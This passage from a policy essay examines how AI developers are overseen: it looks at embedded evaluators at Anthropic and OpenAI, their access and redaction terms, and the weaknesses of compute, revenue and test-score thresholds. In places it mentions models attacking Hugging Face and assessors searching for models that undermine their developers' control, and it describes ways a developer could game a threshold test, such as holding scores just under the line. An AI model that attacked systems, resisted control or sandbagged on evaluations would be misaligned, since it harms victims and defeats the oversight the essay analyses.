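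Anthropic promised this kind of access in September 2026. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive it. Сизов (2026) reported for a Ukrainian news site, in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compared the researchers to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

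Under these terms Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

The terms used to be much weaker. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions when Anthropic checked the review. But a vetoed review would not be published, so published reviews can't show how often a company would have suppressed an unfavourable one.

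METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed came out three weeks after the October announcement, but Anthropic's redaction rights were broader than the company had described. METR wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. An older agreement may have applied, since METR had begun the work in August. The next reviews will show whether the narrow categories limit what Anthropic removes.

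When the chair of a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the company could not provide the unredacted report. Like McCandlish, she conceded that withholding it makes METR's work harder to check, and she called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. PCAOB inspectors, by contrast, have a legal right to American audit firms' files.

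### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Each has a limited task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors.
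- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these tasks requires the assessors to decide whether OpenAI has correctly judged a model to be above or below a capability threshold. They may find relevant evidence, but no one has asked them for the equivalent of an auditor's attestation.

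The terms also restrict what the public will learn. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face in July had never been released. If Transluce found a similar model in December, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full findings, but it couldn't tell the public. OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication.

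The rules on talking to employees are also strict. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. In the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues traced, employees exposed more frauds than auditors did, so assessors who can't speak freely with staff lose one of the best sources of information about problems.

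OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also has a procedure for using what assessors hear informally. Apollo, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, explains that it can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

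An evaluator's right to report a refusal can discourage a developer from refusing. In the disclosure models, a firm can stay silent without arousing much suspicion when outsiders can't tell whether it has information to withhold. If Apollo writes that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement about its training, readers at least know that the information exists. They can become more suspicious, and OpenAI has to consider that before it refuses. Transluce will likewise list which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined.

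These arrangements are still better than those in the summer. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, a few weeks before that model took part in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published summary.

Evaluators have sometimes done their work with little kept secret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model. METR stated that, except where noted, no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

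### Who pays and who chooses

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment of the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either. In this respect AI evaluators are more independent than financial auditors, whose clients pay them every year.

In Gujarat, though, factories both chose and paid their auditors, and AI developers still choose their evaluators. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest. Evaluators need access to unreleased models for their research and reputation, so the risk of losing that access could influence them much as the risk of losing fees influences an auditor.

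Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would have to withdraw if it followed the accounting profession's independence rules, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job. Its assessment of Anthropic's research used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks.

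METR's published work counts against the idea that it simply protects Anthropic. It reported that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the research threshold by July, a conclusion the company had not drawn publicly. It had also criticised Anthropic's case in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. It said it was more confident because people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Gyges's point about revocable authority still holds, because Anthropic was free to ignore these criticisms, whereas an auditor that finds a material weakness can make the company publish an unfavourable opinion.

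Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its task looks like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which suggests that it values its independence. Still, an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might buy it. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

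### No standard to audit against

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules, and must follow published auditing standards themselves. AI evaluators have very few comparable rules or standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature because companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Models may also do well on published tests simply because they learned to do so in training.

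Similarly, OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. Evaluators have begun to standardise the conditions of their work. Transluce will describe its access using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This will help readers compare how free different evaluators were, but it won't define how much help to a novice is "meaningful".

Materiality is in principle as vague as the thresholds in AI safety frameworks, but auditors' materiality figures are fairly predictable from a company's size. Financial auditors had decades of practice and shared numerical benchmarks. Without similar benchmarks, an auditor who disagrees with an AI developer's threshold determination can offer only a second opinion. The developer can reply that reasonable experts differ, as companies often did when the SEC questioned their materiality judgments.

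### The proposal for frontier AI audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed building a profession that could do this work. They want auditors to see non-public information and examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They argue that publishing more documents would not be enough, because many of the details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret.

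Audits differ in how much they can rule out, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What it offers | Status in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice; auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them | Baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
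| 3 | Still fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would discourage developers from presenting a quick test as a full audit. They also make clear that nobody can yet prove a developer isn't hiding something important. METR's work at Anthropic probably comes close to the second level, since METR saw internal data and interviewed staff.

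Several of Brundage and colleagues' recommendations address the problems that accounting researchers found. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before joining a company they had audited or auditing a former employer. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the developer, and for a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Audit conclusions would lapse once their main assumptions no longer held.

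Many of the paper's contributors work at organisations that would conduct these audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they would benefit from demand for audits. They also know the practical obstacles better than most. The proposal leaves open who would set the standard for a capability threshold. An auditor needs that standard before it can tell a developer that its determination is wrong.

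Measured against the audits of financial controls, the arrangements of late 2026 look like this:

| Feature | Audits of financial controls | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required by law | Yes, above a certain size | No | No |
| Who chooses the auditor | The board's audit committee | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | The company | No fee; Anthropic supplies computing | No fee for Transluce; OpenAI supplies computing |
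| Opinion on the company's own verdict | Yes, every year | Yes, in reviews of risk reports | Not among the announced tasks |
| Company's control over publication | Must publish the opinion | Can redact, no veto | Can request redactions and delays |
| Agreed standard for the verdict | Yes | No | No |
| Outside inspection of the auditor | PCAOB | None | None |

### Audits that the law will require

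Illinois will be the first American state to require audits of large frontier developers. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The European Union's voluntary code of practice already asks developers to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

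A legal duty to undergo audits will stop a developer from ending them when it dislikes the results, but it won't guarantee that the audits find much. American law already required attestation at many of the companies in Rice and Weber's sample whose weaknesses nobody reported. If the Illinois auditors mainly check whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass easily.

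An annual audit may also be too slow. OpenAI rated Astra below its High threshold for self-improvement, then above it eleven weeks later, after releasing a new version. An audit that approved the first rating could still have been the latest one available months after the second. Auditors could review each major determination as the developer makes it, and use the annual audit to check the process.

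Illinois could also follow Gujarat's example by assigning auditors at random from an approved list, paying them from a levy on developers, and having a second team rerun a random sample of their tests. But random assignment needs a reasonably long list, and few organisations can currently evaluate a frontier model. Several of the best qualified already work with the developers they would have to audit.

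## Fixed numerical rules in place of judgment

An auditor could check a threshold determination much more easily if it depended on a single number. Legal scholars call a fixed test, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, a rule. They call a test that requires judgment, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a standard. The police can enforce the speed limit with a camera, and a driver caught at 130 has little to dispute. But a driver doing 99 in thick fog is within the limit even though that speed is dangerous.

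In 1992, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that rules take more work to write, because lawmakers must work out the answers in advance, while standards take more work to apply, because people must work out each case separately. Rules therefore suit decisions that recur often in the same form. Banks rate thousands of similar loans, whereas AI developers only occasionally decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the models and tests change from one decision to the next. By this reasoning, AI thresholds should be standards. But rules also leave less room for bias, which matters when the person applying them would benefit from a particular answer.

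### Leases written to stay under the line

American accounting for leases relied on fixed percentages for about forty years. From 1977, a company had to record a lease as debt if it met any of four tests. Two of them were numerical: the lease covered at least 75% of the asset's useful life, or the payments were worth at least 90% of the asset's value. If a lease met none, the company kept it off the balance sheet and described the payments in a footnote.

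Suppose an airline wants a $100 million aircraft that will last 20 years. If it signs a 15-year lease with payments worth $90 million today, it has to record $90 million of debt. If it signs a 14-year lease with payments worth $89 million, it doesn't have to record any, although it will use the aircraft for almost as long and owes almost as much.

In 1988, Eugene Imhoff and Jacob Thomas studied how companies had responded to the rule. Companies replaced leases that counted as debt with leases that did not, and with other kinds of financing. They also issued shares and repaid ordinary loans. Companies with the most leases that the new rule would move onto the balance sheet changed the most, so a general shift in the leasing market probably doesn't explain the changes. Some of these responses reduced companies' debt, but rewriting a lease to stay under 90% mostly made the debt harder to see.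 In 2005, SEC staff estimated that listed companies owed about $1.25 trillion in future payments on leases that were missing from their balance sheets.

Since 2019, listed companies have had to record nearly all leases longer than 12 months, which gives them a reason to sign 12-month leases instead. The new rule still separates two types of lease, but it replaces the percentages with phrases such as "major part" of the asset's life. Under the official guidance, though, using 75% and 90% is a reasonable way to interpret those phrases. Accountants who apply a vague phrase thousands of times tend to settle on a number, as they did with the 5% rule of thumb for materiality.

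### Does a vaguer rule make managers more careful?

In an experiment published in 2011, Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis asked experienced financial executives to classify a lease under either a precise accounting standard or a less precise one. Those with the less precise standard were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment, which kept the lease off the balance sheet. A strong audit committee also restrained executives, but mainly when the standard was precise. A second experiment suggested that the less precise standard reduced aggressive reporting because executives who could not point to a fixed percentage worried more that regulators would second-guess them, so they tried harder to reflect what the lease really was.

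The executives had no money at stake, and those who made the aggressive choice under the precise standard were arguably just following the rule. The explanation also assumes that someone will second-guess the decision. Executives of listed companies expect questions from auditors, the SEC and investors' lawyers. An AI developer that interprets "meaningful counterfactual assistance" generously has less to fear, so vague wording may restrain it less.

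Evidence from real audits is less favourable to vague rules. In 2002, Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley analysed 515 attempts by managers to manipulate earnings, as described by 253 auditors. Managers tended to restructure transactions where the accounting standard was precise and to bias their judgments where it was imprecise. Auditors were less likely to correct these attempts than others. Similarly, an AI developer could train a model to finish just below a fixed score, or argue about what a vague threshold means.

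Precise rules could also protect a company that followed them from lawsuits, or help investors prove that it did not. Dain Donelson, John McInnis and Richard Mergenthaler tested both ideas in 2012, rating accounting standards on features such as fixed thresholds and exceptions. Investors were less likely to sue over errors that involved the more rule-like standards, but there was no clear link with how the lawsuits ended. Investors may have sued less often because they usually have to prove intent, and a mistake in applying a complicated rule looks innocent. This protection may not extend to California's AI law, under which a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework even if it acted in good faith.

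### Companies that shrink to avoid regulation

Many American securities rules apply only to companies above a certain public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, looked for bunching at three thresholds, meaning an unusual number of companies just below each one. Below $25 million, companies could publish less detailed reports. Below $75 million, they did not need an auditor's attestation of their financial controls. Below $700 million, newly listed companies were exempt from several requirements, including the attestation.

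Ewens and colleagues found that companies bunched below all three lines, but only in the years when the rules applied, and found no bunching at amounts that triggered no regulation. Companies just below the lines had more debt and paid more to shareholders than those just above, but did not invest less. A company with a float of $80 million could, for example, borrow $6 million, buy back shares and end up at $74 million. Companies just below the lines were also more likely to release bad news in the second quarter of their financial year, when the SEC's rules measure the float, but not in the third. A size threshold can therefore change when investors hear bad news, even though it has nothing to do with the news.

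A company far above a threshold would have to distort its finances too much to get below it. The researchers estimated the cost of compliance by finding the companies for which avoidance was only just worthwhile. They put the total at 4.1% of the median company's market value. In the published version, *Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024), the lowest of the separate estimates for the three sets of rules is 1.2%. These figures depend on an estimate from outside the study of how much extra debt harms a company. The bunching at $75 million was also modest, and it had almost disappeared by 2010.

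Lawmakers can discourage avoidance by setting the threshold well below the amount of computation a company needs. A developer that needs 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations to train a competitive model can easily trim the run to stay under 10²⁶, but would have to cut about nine tenths of the computation to stay under 10²⁵. Researchers will struggle to detect such trimming because there are few developers and they rarely publish how much computation they use.

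### A dollar threshold that companies choose

The SEC combines a fixed number with a company's own judgment in its rule on environmental proceedings. For decades, a listed company had to disclose an environmental case brought against it by a government if the potential penalty was at least $100,000. In August 2020, the SEC raised this amount to $300,000 and let a company choose a different threshold if it considers that threshold reasonably designed to capture material cases. The chosen threshold can't exceed the lower of $1 million and 1% of the company's current assets (cash and other assets it expects to use or sell within about a year). The company must state its choice, and any change to it, in every annual and quarterly report. It must still disclose a smaller case that is material to its business.

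A company with $50 million of current assets can therefore choose any threshold up to $500,000, and a company with $100 million or more can choose one up to $1 million. Suppose the larger company faces possible penalties of $250,000, $700,000 and $1.2 million. It reports the two larger cases under the standard threshold, but only the largest under a $1 million threshold. Investors lose information about the $700,000 case, but they know the company expects any unreported penalty to be below $1 million. If managers could use their judgment alone, a company that reported nothing might have no cases, or it might have a $5 million case that its managers considered immaterial.

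ExxonMobil and Chevron both chose $1 million, the highest amount available. That is tiny for companies of their size, so the choice is weak evidence of secrecy. Researchers do not seem to have published a systematic count of companies' choices. If many smaller companies also chose the maximum, the cap would largely determine the thresholds, with little role for the companies' judgment.

The rule lets a company that expects a $700,000 penalty raise its threshold from $300,000 to $1 million and leave the case out. The company has to disclose the new threshold, which might prompt investors to ask why it changed, but not the penalty. The SEC could close this gap by making a higher threshold apply only to cases that begin after the change.

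A fixed amount also achieves little if nobody enforces it. In 1998, the US Environmental Protection Agency examined whether companies had reported penalty cases above the old $100,000 threshold and found a non-disclosure rate of about 74%. The agency could check because it had its own records of the penalties. An investor who read only the companies' reports would have had no reason to suspect an omission.

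### Computation thresholds

Lawmakers who set numerical thresholds for AI have mostly based them on the computation used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The threshold mainly determines who bears the burden of proof, because the developer of a model above it can try to show that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below it.

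California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and has no such procedure for exceptions. According to the California Assembly's analysis, a developer that reaches only this threshold must report critical safety incidents and publish a brief transparency report. Only developers that also pass $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework, and LexBlog notes that this figure is based on the previous year. New York will use the same compute and revenue thresholds.

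These laws assume that more computation means more capability. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) call computation a coarse measure whose relationship to capability changes as algorithms improve. They would use it only to set the minimum level of control, and raise that level based on tests of dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic has since shown how much weaker the link between training compute and capability has become. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the statement that many used "considerably less" and notes that the figures include reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. Most of the year's Claude models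 therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

The strongest models may still fall under the rule. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer, but it does not owe California a transparency report for each of its other models.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic concluded that a rule based only on a threshold of 10²⁶ training FLOPs can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic called that threshold a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to bring in more models from Anthropic than from most competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. This makes the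 recommendation more credible, although the extra reports would not be a large burden for a company that already publishes long system cards.

A lower threshold will also become outdated. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. Cutting the threshold to a tenth would therefore make up for only about two years and one month of progress, or just over one year if algorithms improved at twice that pace. The Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. In California, a state department can recommend a change, but the legislature has to pass it.

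A computation threshold also lacks the usual advantage of a bright-line rule, that outsiders can check it, because developers normally keep the figure secret for competitive reasons. IT之家 reports that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's figure, so anyone relying on those estimates could have assumed that the California law covered models it did not. The total also depends on what the developer counts. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, then uses its answers to train a smaller model with 2 × 10²⁵. The smaller model may keep much of the larger one's ability, but it exceeds 10²⁶ only if the law also counts the larger model's training.

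McCandlish also said that relying on the computation threshold had left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules. Lowering the threshold probably wouldn't have brought it under them, because the attack isn't known to have caused the injuries or damage that California's law requires before an incident must be reported. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed his broader 2024 bill instead (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen the law. The attack was reportable in Europe, but Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that future attacks may not be.

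### Other numbers lawmakers could use

The main alternatives to computation fail in different ways:

| Number | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Only if the developer shares it | Misses abilities from later training |
| Revenue | Usually | Measures a company's size, not its models |
| Test score | If they can rerun the test | Models reach the maximum or learn the answers |
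| Days allowed for reporting an incident | Only once the incident is public | The developer has to notice the incident first |

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that each laboratory set limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss tracks capability better than computation does, because a more efficient algorithm also lowers loss. But it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but thinks a complete system would have to compensate for the drawbacks of using loss.

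Gross revenue is much harder for companies to manipulate than public float, which is partly why Ewens and colleagues studied float. California also adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't escape the threshold by splitting into subsidiaries. But a laboratory can raise billions of dollars and train a dangerous model before it sells anything. If a developer's revenue rises from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, California won't require a framework from it until 2028. A revenue threshold is a reasonable way to spare small companies the paperwork, but it is a poor guide to which models need safeguards.

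A test score is closer to the danger itself, which is why developers already use scores as warning signs. But models eventually reach the maximum score, as they did on OpenAI's old hacking tests, or learn the answers in training. Scores also vary by chance. If a model's true ability is exactly at the threshold, it has about an even chance of scoring below it on any one run. A developer that runs the test three times and reports the lowest score has a seven in eight chance of staying below the threshold, assuming the runs are independent. The rule would have to fix the number of runs, the tools the model can use and how refusals are scored. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own measures and protect them against gaming. Keeping the questions secret could be one way to do this.

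The effect of a reporting deadline, such as the SEC's four-day rule for cyberattacks, depends largely on when it starts. The EU's code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A deadline that started with the attack itself would give developers a stronger reason to monitor their models, but it would also punish some who could not reasonably have known that their model was involved.

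### A fixed trigger with a judged verdict

Lawmakers could use a fixed number to determine when an outsider must examine a model, and leave the verdict to the outsider's judgment. The output floor for banks similarly limits self-assessment without replacing it.

Suppose developers build 100 models, ten of which have a dangerous ability. On an imperfect test, five of the dangerous models score at least 80 and another four score between 50 and 79. Of the 90 harmless models, three score at least 80 and another 24 score between 50 and 79. Safeguards cost $10 million per model and an outside review costs $500,000. Reviewers who examine all 36 models that scored 50 or more recognise eight of the nine dangerous ones, but wrongly require safeguards for three of the 27 harmless ones. Three possible rules would then work out as follows:

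| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models given safeguards | Cost of reviews and needless safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards required at a score of 80 | 5 | 3 | $30 million |
| Safeguards required at a score of 50 | 1 | 27 | $270 million |
| Review required at 50; reviewers decide | 2 | 3 | $48 million |

Compared with the rule that requires safeguards at 80, the reviews cost $18 million and catch three more dangerous models. Requiring safeguards at 50 catches a fourth, for another $222 million. That is worthwhile if releasing one dangerous model without safeguards would cause more than $222 million of expected harm, which is plausible for biological weapons. In that case, reviewers could instead require safeguards for every model they can't show to be harmless.

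The review also gives developers less reason to manipulate the score. Reaching a score of 50 costs a developer $10 million if safeguards are automatic, but an average of about $3.6 million if the score only triggers a review, because 11 of the 36 reviewed models end up needing safeguards. But a developer that knows its model is dangerous can expect to lose about $9.4 million under the review rule, so it has almost as much reason to keep the score at 49 as it would if safeguards were automatic. The reviewers should therefore run the test themselves, and some reviews should happen whatever the score. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviews after major events such as new releases and serious incidents, which are harder for a developer to avoid than a high score.

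Anthropic's policy for automated research works in the opposite order, because the company's own verdict determines whether outside review is required. If the policy had called for a review once Anthropic's central estimate of acceleration reached 1.5 times the baseline rate, the August report would have triggered one, because the private estimate was just below 2. Nobody would have had to agree first on whether the true figure was above 2. Such a rule would also have to specify the calculation in advance, because METR's estimate varied widely with its assumptions.

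Developers could set the trigger themselves, as companies do under the SEC's environmental rule. They know better than lawmakers which tests are still informative, so each could choose its own test and score, within a legal limit, and publish the choice before testing begins. A developer could raise its trigger from 50 to 60 when a test became outdated, but it would have to announce the change. If it had to do so three months ahead, it could not use the change to avoid reviewing a model that had just scored 55.
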